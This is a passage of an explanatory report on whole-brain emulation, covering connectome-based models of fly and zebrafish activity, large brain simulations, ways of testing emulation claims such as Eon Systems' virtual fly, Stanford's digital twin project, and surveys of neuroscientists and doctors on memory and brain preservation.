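A different approach is to give each type of neuron its own properties and search for values that make the circuit perform its task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They combined partial maps into a typical local circuit and repeated it across the eye, so the wiring represents an average fly rather than a particular one.

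The model gave neurons of the same type the same resting voltage and response speed. It gave synapses between the same two types the same strength, which it multiplied by the number of synapses. That left 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million without the wiring diagram.

The researchers showed the model scenes from an animated film and adjusted the unknown numbers until a second, smaller network could compute the motion in the scene from the model's activity. This training used no recordings from flies. The researchers trained 50 models this way and compared the best ten with results from 26 published studies. The typical prediction of the ten was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond more strongly to either brightening or dimming. The models also identified T4 and T5, the fly's main motion-detecting neurons.

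The model needed both the full wiring and the training to predict activity well. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it correctly predicted whether neurons preferred brightening or dimming, but not which direction of motion they preferred. It predicted activity poorly when it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

To use this method for emulation, researchers must know what a circuit does before they train a model to do it. Motion detection is an unusually clear task. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, points out that nobody knows what most circuits in a brain do, so it remains to be seen whether the method would work for a whole brain.

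### Same wiring, different activity

The 50 models also differed from one another. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did so in one group of models, but in a second group they responded most to downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the direction reversed did almost as well as those with the correct direction.

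Two neurons are enough to show how the same wiring can produce different activity. Suppose that A and B each make ten excitatory synapses on the other, and that a spike delivers k millivolts through each synapse. A neuron fires if it receives at least 7 millivolts in one time step. If s(t) is 1 when a neuron fires at step t and 0 when it doesn't, then

s_B(t+1) = 1 if 10k × s_A(t) ≥ 7, and 0 otherwise,

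and the same rule applies with A and B swapped.

If A fires once when k is 0.5, B receives 5 millivolts and does not fire, so activity stops. If k is 0.8, B receives 8 millivolts and fires, which makes A fire again, and the two alternate indefinitely. A connectome that recorded only the number of synapses would be identical in both cases.

Someone who recorded A for a few steps could tell which case it is, and so what B is doing, without recording B. They couldn't tell the exact value of k, but that doesn't matter here because every value from 0.7 upwards produces the same activity.

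*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied the same problem in larger networks. One simulated network, the teacher, represented the brain. A second, the student, had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring alone often did not determine the activity, but with recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student could predict the activity of the rest.

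The fly models behave similarly. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also selects those with the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that send signals to T4c. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that activity is easier to predict when wiring is sparse. In artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, predictions based on which neurons connect, but not how strongly, had a correlation of 0.85 with true activity when 10 percent of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. This is encouraging because real brains are sparsely wired.

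These results are less encouraging for brains whose neurons follow rules missing from the model. A student network can match its teacher because both follow the same kind of equations. In the worm, Randi and colleagues could not match the measurements even by adjusting every connection, partly because some signals didn't travel through the connections.

How researchers collect the recordings also matters. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because an unrecorded third neuron drives both. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* therefore proposes stimulating neurons to measure cause and effect, using the connectome as a first guess about which neurons influence which.

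### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test built from a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish as it saw nine kinds of visual display. The neurons glow more brightly when active, and the microscope scanned the whole brain every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either the last 4 or the last 256 scans and must predict each neuron's brightness in the next 32, which cover about half a minute.

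The score is the mean absolute error. For N neurons at one moment, this is

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted brightness − actual brightness|,

which the researchers then average over the test period. They measure brightness as a change from each neuron's baseline, so an error of 0.01 is one percent of the baseline.

The best model designed by people has an error of 0.0182 when it predicts the next scan from the last four, according to *Aster* (2026). Aster, an AI system that writes and improves programs, produced a model with the same score that took 190 times less computing to train. A low error can partly reflect neurons whose brightness hardly changes, since they are easy to predict. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) also reports an error below 0.02, but for estimated probabilities of firing, so the two scores are not comparable.

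The models are easier to judge when compared with simple guesses. One guess is that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average, and another is that the neuron will respond as it did on average when the fish saw the same display before. Models mostly beat both. But when they had to predict 32 scans ahead from four scans, only 53 of 120 runs did better than the guess based on the display. Errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory. Nobody knows the lowest possible error, because some of the brain's activity is random.

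Predicting later activity from earlier recordings is hard in other data too. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses recordings from several brain regions, found that when the test data came after the training data, the task was so hard that scores barely separated good models from bad ones.

The models tested on ZAPBench so far do not use the fish's wiring. Researchers also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope and have been correcting the resulting wiring map, so later models should be able to use it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which describes a Google system that wrote some of the forecasting models, calls the map a unique opportunity to build wiring into such models. Those models will be a good test of whether a vertebrate's own connectome improves predictions of its brain activity.

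Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a simulated zebrafish with 36 neural units, in which they knew every connection and rule. They had an AI system write and improve programs that predicted the units' activity. The best programs beat standard forecasting methods on the kinds of display they had trained on, but they did worse on a new kind and got the influences between units wrong. When the researchers told the system which connections existed, but not how strong they were, it found programs with roughly the right strengths and signs, and these also worked on the new display.

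They also scored the fish's true rules, but without the fish's visual input. The true rules did worse than guessing that activity would stay at its recent average, because activity in the simulated brain dies out without input. A correct model of a brain can therefore score below a trivial guess on a prediction benchmark that leaves out what the animal senses.

The circuit had only 36 units, and the researchers could observe everything that affected it, which nobody can do in a real fish. But the experiment is good evidence that wiring and recordings provide different information, and that a model may need both.

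### Mammals and human-scale simulations

No one has mapped a mammal's complete connectome, so models of mammalian brains fill in most of the connections from statistics, such as how often two types of neuron connect. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, point out that even the best available data on connections do not fully determine such models. They adjusted the connections in a model of a macaque's visual cortex so that the network would neither fall silent nor become unstable, and after small changes its activity looked realistic. This is a sensible way to study cortex in general, but the adjusted connections were not measured in any brain.

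Some newer models start from the wiring of the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) describes networks whose initial connections reflect that wiring. They do better on decision tasks than networks without it. This suggests that the wiring is useful, but a network can do a task well without its activity matching the mouse's.

Other teams have focused on size. IBM researchers simulated 530 billion very simple neurons in 2012, about six times the number in a human brain. A Japanese team simulated a cerebellum of human size in 2020, and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons in 2024. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse cortex with more detailed neurons.

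| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | Sequoia, about 1.6 million processor cores | 26 minutes |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 10 minutes |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | Fugaku supercomputer | about 30 seconds |

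For comparison, Shiu's fly brain takes about five minutes per simulated second on a single processor thread.

Having the right number of neurons is almost no evidence that a model matches a brain. A programmer can create 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, and connect them at random.

The Fudan model does use some data from a real person. Its long-range connections come from brain scans that show bundles of fibres but not synapses, and the team adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of the person's brain activity. But each point in an activity scan reflects blood flow around hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a huge number of different networks could produce the same average. Researchers know nearly every connection in the worm and can record its individual neurons, but models of the worm still don't reproduce its brain activity well.

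The large runs do show that computers can handle simple neurons in human numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron, with its synapses, needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the 288-gigabyte GPUs they cite. The Fudan team used more GPUs than that. More detailed neurons would need more memory, but for simple neurons, the lack of measurements to put into the model is a bigger limit than memory.

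## How claims of a successful emulation are tested

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked around, cleaned itself and ate. A couple of days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Millions of people saw the claim, and neuroscientists quickly disputed it (Zeleznikow-Johnston and Hayworth, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Preserving Hope newsletter). The dispute is partly about what Eon's model does and partly about what would count as success, because researchers have no agreed test for an emulation.

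### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements roughly in order of difficulty.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
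| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking state or deep sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a job |
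| 6b | Mind emulation | The same kind of subjective experience as the original |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

The first three levels are collections of data, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't count them as emulations. They also set aside the last three, which they consider poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

Level 5 requires a copy to resemble its original more than anyone else alive, and to keep most of the original's memories and skills. The first requirement is much easier to meet, because telling one person from eight billion others takes only 33 bits. A copy could meet it and still lack nearly everything the original remembered. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise its emulation, which is reasonable for a dog but hard to apply to a fly.

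### A minimum standard

Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's design on seven dimensions. The table shows both ends of each scale and what their "minimal brain emulation" needs, according to the web edition.

| Dimension | Least detailed | Minimum | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Accurate map of synapses | Same as the minimum |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
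| Cell types | One | Several | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Units that don't spike | Spiking neurons without a shape | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Fine enough to follow spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | Not mentioned | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not mentioned | Several interacting systems with feedback |

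Neuromodulation is signalling by chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The minimum includes neither neuromodulation nor plasticity, so a model could apparently qualify even if it never learned or became hungry.

The standard can be applied to the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues, which Eon uses. The model has a measured connectome and spiking neurons, but it distinguishes types of neuron only by whether they excite or inhibit others, so it probably fails on cell types. Whether it covers the whole brain depends on whose count one uses. Shiu and colleagues included 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the map, or 91.5 percent, which passes the original 90 percent threshold of Zanichelli and colleagues but fails their later one of 95 percent. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the number as about 140,000, which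 passes both thresholds. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives 125,000, or 89.8 percent, which fails both. Some of these figures are probably rounded, and the difference is unlikely to matter much to how a fly's brain works.

Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how closely a model's predictions match a real brain. There is less evidence on this measure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and describes their modelling of connections as strong but the validation of their behaviour as limited.

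### Comparing a copy with the original

The most direct test compares the model's neural activity with recordings that the modellers did not use to build it. But the score a good emulation should get is not obvious. Suppose an animal sees the same display twice, and one neuron's two series of responses have a correlation of 0.49 because part of its activity is random. A model that perfectly predicted the neuron's average response would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7 with either series.

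A perfect emulation would do worse than a model that predicts the neuron's average activity, because it would have random activity of its own, like the real neuron. Its correlation with a real series would be only 0.49. Ranking models by how well they predict therefore favours a smooth average over a faithful copy, unless researchers run the copy many times and average the results.

There is no simple way to compare the activity of two large networks. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a set of measurements, including how much the neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to stimulation. A copy could match on all of these and still have important errors. For example, a copy that had swapped the names of two of the person's colleagues would call both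 by the wrong name, but the statistics would hardly change.

The recordings are also incomplete. Nobody has captured every spike in any animal's brain, and the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. A memory the animal didn't use during the recording could be missing from the model without affecting the score.

Researchers can also give the model a body and compare its behaviour with the original's. For people, Linssen and Koene list standard psychological tests, such as finding a way through a maze, planning several moves ahead, or naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. The copy should match the person's score, even if that score is low. If the person was dyslexic, the copy should be too. Because people's scores vary from day to day, a fair test would allow the copy's scores to differ from the original's by the same amount. Linssen and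 Koene also expect that discovering it had been uploaded could change the copy's personality and goals, so they suggest testing it straight after the procedure.

Tests of a copy's abilities can show that it has lost one, but they can't show whose copy it is, because many people have similar scores. If behaviour depends mostly on the body or its surroundings, it can be convincing even when the brain model is poor.

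A model can pass tests of activity and behaviour even if its neurons influence each other in the wrong way. For example, neuron A might drive neuron B in the model, while a third neuron drives both in the brain. Silencing A would then stop B from firing in the model but not in the brain. Researchers look for such differences with perturbation tests, in which they make the same change to the brain and the model, as Shiu and colleagues did for many of their predictions.

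Perturbation tests provide the best evidence that a model has the right causal structure, but researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. A fly's brain has 9.7 billion pairs of neurons, so activating one pair every 30 seconds would take more than 9,000 years, and some effects might appear only when three or more neurons change together. If the scan destroys the original brain, researchers must also finish all their experiments on it before scanning.

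### Deciding what to leave out

The same tests can help modellers decide how much detail they need. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until the results noticeably change. They also suggest generating artificial brain tissue on a computer, so that researchers know the true wiring and can see how much of it their software recovers.

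Linssen and Koene explain that if a model's time step is too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't. The error gradually disappears as the step gets shorter, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation required. A modeller could shorten the step until the measurements stop changing. The same method works for choosing the number of compartments used to model a neuron, though there is no established rule for how much error is acceptable.

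Testing each simplification separately might not be enough, because small effects can add up. Linssen and Koene compare them to the hundreds of genetic differences associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Suppose a modeller makes 100 simplifications, and each changes a test score by a twentieth of a standard deviation, too little to notice. Together, the changes typically add up to half a standard deviation if their directions are random, and to five standard deviations if they are all in the same direction. So the modeller also has to test the final model, with all the simplifications in place.

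Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. There is no agreement on which tests to include or what score is good enough. Linssen and Koene expect that companies would offer emulations of different quality at different prices. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which held a workshop on validation in 2025. The foundation's main research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, addresses the same problem and was still in development when the foundation responded to Eon's announcement.

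### Memories that the builders did not know

The person's family would care more about whether the copy remembers their life together. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if people who know the person can't tell which of the two is answering them. But a language model trained on the person's diary might also pass for a while, and the family could only check things they already knew.

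A better test would ask about specific memories that nobody involved in building the copy knew about. Linssen and Koene include personal memories among their possible tests, and the Carboncopies Foundation asks whether an upload carries an individual's memories. Neither describes a procedure, but one could be fairly simple. Before the scan, the person would answer 20 multiple-choice questions about private events, and somebody would seal the answers. Later, an examiner who hadn't seen them would ask the emulation the same questions.

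If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would get all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts. A spouse, or a language model with access to the diary, might know enough to get half of the answers right on average. They would then get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Because random guessing is too easy to beat, the researchers should also give the questions to the spouse and the language model.

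The most convincing questions would be about things the person remembered wrongly. Suppose the person's sealed answer is that their childhood home had a green front door, but an old photograph shows a blue one. A faithful copy would answer "green", whereas a model based on photographs and letters would answer "blue".

If a copy answered 18 out of 20 questions about the person's memories correctly, the share of memories it had kept could easily be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, even if the questions were a random sample of those memories. A low score would also be hard to interpret. The memories might be present but inaccessible, as in the drugged mice that froze only when light switched on the right neurons. The person might also have answered differently when asked a second time.

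Researchers could try a similar test on flies. They would train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, choosing the smell for each fly by tossing a coin, then scan the brains and give the maps to modellers who didn't know the results. The probability of all ten models avoiding the right smell by luck would be 1 in 1,024. The model's behaviour would reveal the memory, so nobody would need to know how to read it from the wiring. The main obstacle is the cost of correcting ten brain maps.

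### The fly that Eon announced

Eon's team built its fly by connecting models that already existed. The brain is the one by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu is on the team. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. According to Eon Systems, the brain and the body interact in a loop with four steps:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on a leg, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
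2. The brain model computes how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands for the body.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The loop runs about 67 times per simulated second. Eon concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours. A signal in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross a synapse, so it could cross up to eight synapses between updates from the body.

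Most of the output neurons the software reads are descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and they work in groups. Eon manually selected a few. For example, oDN1 controls the virtual fly's forward speed, and DNa01 and DNa02 control its steering. For feeding, the software reads the proboscis motor neuron MN9. The team also manually set how strongly some of these neurons affect the body, such as how much a given firing rate changes the turning speed.

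In a real fly, the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Instead, it moves its legs using separate programs that researchers had trained to imitate walking and other movements of real flies. The brain model can start and steer the walking program, but it doesn't coordinate the leg movements.

The brain model doesn't learn either, and it largely leaves out internal states such as hunger, so it can't represent the difference between a fly that has just eaten and one that is starving. The video also shows flickering activity from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

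Zeleznikow-Johnston and Hayworth argue in Preserving Hope that a simple script could replace the brain and produce much the same video. With steering added, the script needs only three rules:

1. If there is dust on the antennae, groom.
2. Otherwise, if there is food within reach, eat.
3. Otherwise, walk towards the stronger taste.

At first there is no dust and no food within reach, so the fly walks. When enough dust has built up, it stops and the grooming program moves its forelegs over its antennae. Once the antennae are clean, it walks on until it reaches the food and eats. The same programs would move the same joints as in Eon's version, so a viewer could hardly tell the difference.

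The video is therefore very weak evidence about the brain model. Apart from steering, the fly makes four choices among walking, grooming and eating. It walks, grooms, walks again and eats. There are only 81 possible sequences, so getting the right one provides at most about six bits of evidence about a model with 50 million synapses. The evidence is even weaker because the surroundings leave only one sensible action at each point.

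Carboncopies goes further and argues that signals from a random generator, or from a model of another animal's brain, could make this body appear to behave like a fly. The foundation illustrates this with a diagram, not an experiment. Random commands would probably make the fly groom when it was clean and eat when there was no food, but each movement would still look realistic.

In the brain model, the link between tasting sugar and eating comes from the fly's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues showed by shuffling the connection strengths, whereas in the script a programmer wrote that link. But Shiu and colleagues tested the brain model without a body. Eon could have shown what the wiring adds to the whole virtual fly by running it with shuffled connections and then with a script, but its account reports neither comparison.

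Another check would be to look for brain activity that nobody built in. Flies have an internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves around as the fly turns. Both critiques of Eon raise the question of whether the virtual fly has one. Carboncopies also wants the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's. That is the right goal, but nobody can fully test for it yet because no instrument can record every spike in a fly's brain.

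Eon is much more cautious in its technical account than in the announcement. It says the results do not yet prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour, and describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration. Zeleznikow-Johnston and Hayworth consider the account fair and the engineering useful. They object mainly to the word "uploaded", which implies that a particular fly now exists in the computer and could respond to new situations as it would have before.

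Andregg replied in *The Verge* that uploading is not "a binary concept" and has different levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston and Hayworth answer that if this fly is a partial upload, then so was Shiu's brain model before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses data about a brain's wiring. Accuracy does come in degrees, as Andregg says, but the claim "We've uploaded a fruit fly" is unqualified. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, Eon has much of a brain database (level 2) and a small part of a functional emulation (level 3). Even level 3 requires something like a waking or sleeping state, and the neurons in Shiu's model don't fire until stimulated. Eon has since been drafting a framework for stating how faithful an emulation is, which would make such claims easier to check.

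### Stanford's digital twin

A larger project on the human brain raises some of the same questions. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

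The project will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful magnetic resonance scanner will track blood oxygen with a resolution of about a millimetre, but slowly. A helmet will detect the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond, but locate them poorly. In the first experiments, participants will watch and listen to scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. They will use the scanners one after the other, so no moment of brain activity will appear in both recordings.

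Neither scanner can show synapses or single neurons, so this is not a plan for an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons. If a tenth of them were active at once, the active neurons could be any of about 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ different sets, and a measurement of total activity would be the same for every set.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a way around this limit. It predicts that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reach a resolution higher than either scanner's and comparable to that of electrodes inside the brain. Combining these data should rule out many possibilities, but it is hard to see how it could identify individual neurons. Researchers could test the idea with recordings from patients who already have electrodes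 in their brains for medical reasons, as long as the model was not trained on those recordings.

The project's plan for testing predictions is better than Eon's. The researchers intend to test the model on experimental conditions it hasn't seen and on data from other laboratories, and to compare it with simpler models. That comparison would be equivalent to running Eon's fly with a script. However, the researchers don't mention perturbations in their published validation steps, and perturbations matter for one of the project's main aims. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor quoted in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. A model could predict ordinary brain activity well and still be wrong about where to intervene.

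Neuroscientists also disagree about how much such models will explain. In *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026), Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discuss whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. Stanford's model could be useful to doctors even if both questions remain open.

The model would probably fail a test of personal memories. The planned recordings average 140 hours per person, about 0.03 percent of the waking hours in a 70-year life, and most of what the participants remember would never come up during them. The model will also learn from many people at once, so it may describe what their brains have in common better than it describes any one brain. In November 2026 the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

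## What neuroscientists, doctors and philosophers think, according to surveys

Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain or decoded what an animal remembers from a map of its synapses, so opinions about whether either is possible are partly guesswork. Still, a group of engram researchers considered part of the question settled, writing in a 2016 review that there was "a clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories.

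### Neuroscientists on memory and emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked this claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed people who had published on engrams or related topics, and people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the 273 engram researchers with working addresses, 33 replied (12.1 percent), as did 279 of the 3,830 conference attendees (7.3 percent). They offered engram researchers $75 and conference attendees $20 to finish the survey, and 230 people finished.

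Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed with a statement that the structure behind long-term memories consists mainly of which neurons connect and how strong their synapses are, not of molecular or subcellular details. This is a large majority but hardly a clear consensus, since almost three in ten did not agree. The wording may have raised agreement, because it assumed that memories have a structural basis and mentioned that some neuroscientists already held this view.

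Fewer respondents thought that structure alone would be enough to read a memory. The researchers asked them to imagine a static snapshot of an entire brain, detailed enough to include the states of individual biomolecules. Of the respondents, 45.6 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced science could in theory read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from it, and 32.1 percent disagreed. So at least about a quarter of respondents placed memory mainly in connections and synaptic strengths but did not agree that a snapshot containing these would be enough to read one.

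These answers may be consistent. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing brain activity, and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Someone might need information of the second kind to work out what a stored pattern means, even if the snapshot contains the whole pattern. An emulation, though, could use the pattern without anyone interpreting it.

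More than half of respondents also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Many of them must have been among the 70.5 percent who placed memory mainly in synapses. If the majority is right about biomolecules, an ordinary electron-microscope scan would not be enough, but one that also labelled a few important proteins might be.

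### Why a median of 40 percent misleads

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue with chemicals before cooling it for storage. Respondents estimated the probability that, if the procedure worked perfectly, the brain would keep enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent.

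The answers clustered near 10 percent and 75 percent, though, rather than around 41 percent. Many respondents thought the attempt would almost certainly fail, and many others thought it would probably work.

A median can be misleading when opinion is divided like this. If 51 people answer 10 percent and 50 answer 75 percent, the median is 10 percent, but it jumps to 75 percent if one person switches from the lower answer to the higher one. The real answers were more spread out, but their median is also unstable. It was 50 percent among the conference attendees alone, and including the engram researchers, who were only about a tenth of the sample, lowered it by nine points.

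Zeleznikow-Johnston writes in his newsletter post *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* that "the typical respondent" believed the probability was 40 percent. But 40 percent describes neither group well, because it lies between the two peaks. A reader who trusts both groups equally might reasonably settle on about 40 percent, but that would be the reader's own compromise, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

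The engram researchers' median was 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the conference attendees. The difference was not statistically significant, but with at most 33 engram researchers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Younger respondents tended to be more optimistic. Respondents tended to expect other neuroscientists to give answers close to their own, which suggests that many don't realise how divided their field is.

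### Emulations and dates

A harder task is to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". If the builders had a detailed structural map of an animal's brain, but recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species, respondents' median estimate of the probability that this was possible in theory was 40 percent. If they also had recordings of that animal's own brain cells, the median rose to 62 percent. This fits the finding that recordings can supply information about a neural network that its wiring does not.

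The 40 percent for emulation is oddly close to the 41 percent for decoding some memories, since an emulation should need much more information. Respondents may have thought that a preserved brain retains either nearly everything or nearly nothing, or they may not have distinguished carefully between two unfamiliar questions.

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The medians were:

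| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's date for emulating a human brain is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. It is also much later than the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades. Still, only 10.3 percent of respondents put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10 percent.

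### Doctors on preserving the dying

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 American doctors, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They recruited the doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for medical professionals, and paid them $28 or $43 each. They excluded another 41 people who finished the survey in under three minutes.

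The doctors had to imagine an elderly patient who has a cardiac arrest and whose preservation begins within minutes. Scans and biopsies then show that the brain's structure is intact down to the synapses, including the distribution of important biomolecules. The doctors estimated how likely it was that "a significant amount" of the information needed for long-term memory and personality remained, so that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5 percent. On a simpler question, 27.9 percent found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47 percent found it implausible.

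The 25.5 percent figure assumes that preservation went well, so it is not a forecast for real patients. The question also combines whether the information would survive with whether anyone could ever use it, so a doctor who believed only the first might reasonably give a low answer. This makes it hard to compare the doctors with the neuroscientists, who estimated the chances that the information would be there and that it could produce an emulation, not that a patient could be revived.

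Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the figure with the 22 percent of patients who survive to hospital admission after receiving CPR for a cardiac arrest outside a hospital. The CPR figure comes from counting patients, whereas the first figure is a guess about a procedure from which nobody has ever been revived. Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes in the newsletter that the comparison is "a bit apples-to-oranges".

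Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* gives a median of 72 percent for neurosurgeons. That figure is probably a mistake, because the paper reports medians of roughly 20 to 30 percent across specialties. According to the paper, the groups were also too small to compare reliably. The researchers had capped the number of neurosurgeons at 40.

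### Who answered and who asked

More than nine in ten of the invited neuroscientists did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it is less likely that enthusiasts for emulation were especially keen to answer. The people who stopped after the first few questions were similar in age and education to those who finished, but their opinions may have differed.

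The title of the invitation sent to doctors mentioned "preservation procedures", so doctors already interested in the idea may have been more likely to take part. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates. Learning about it may have persuaded them, or optimists may have been more likely to read about it.

All three researchers also have a stake in the answers. According to the disclosures in the neuroscientist study, Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, which offers preservation, and Andrew McKenzie works for a non-profit brain preservation organisation. A grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association with Kendziorra on its board, helped fund the study. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation and says he wants it to work.

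These interests are more likely to have affected the choice and wording of the questions than the counting of the answers. The team published the questions and the raw data, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has invited sceptics to repeat the doctors' survey. McKenzie explains in *How likely is brain preservation to work* that one purpose of the neuroscientist survey was to avoid relying on any single advocate's opinion. That is a good reason to ask many people, but they can share the same gaps in their knowledge, and no poll can replace an experiment in which somebody reads a memory from a preserved brain.

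More than a hundred neuroscientists agreed that a sufficiently detailed snapshot of a brain could in theory reveal a memory. Even with the low response rate, this shows that the idea has support beyond a few enthusiasts.

### Philosophers on uploading

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask the neuroscientists whether an emulation would be conscious. A few doctors raised the subject themselves in written comments, and one wrote, "We don't understand how consciousness works."

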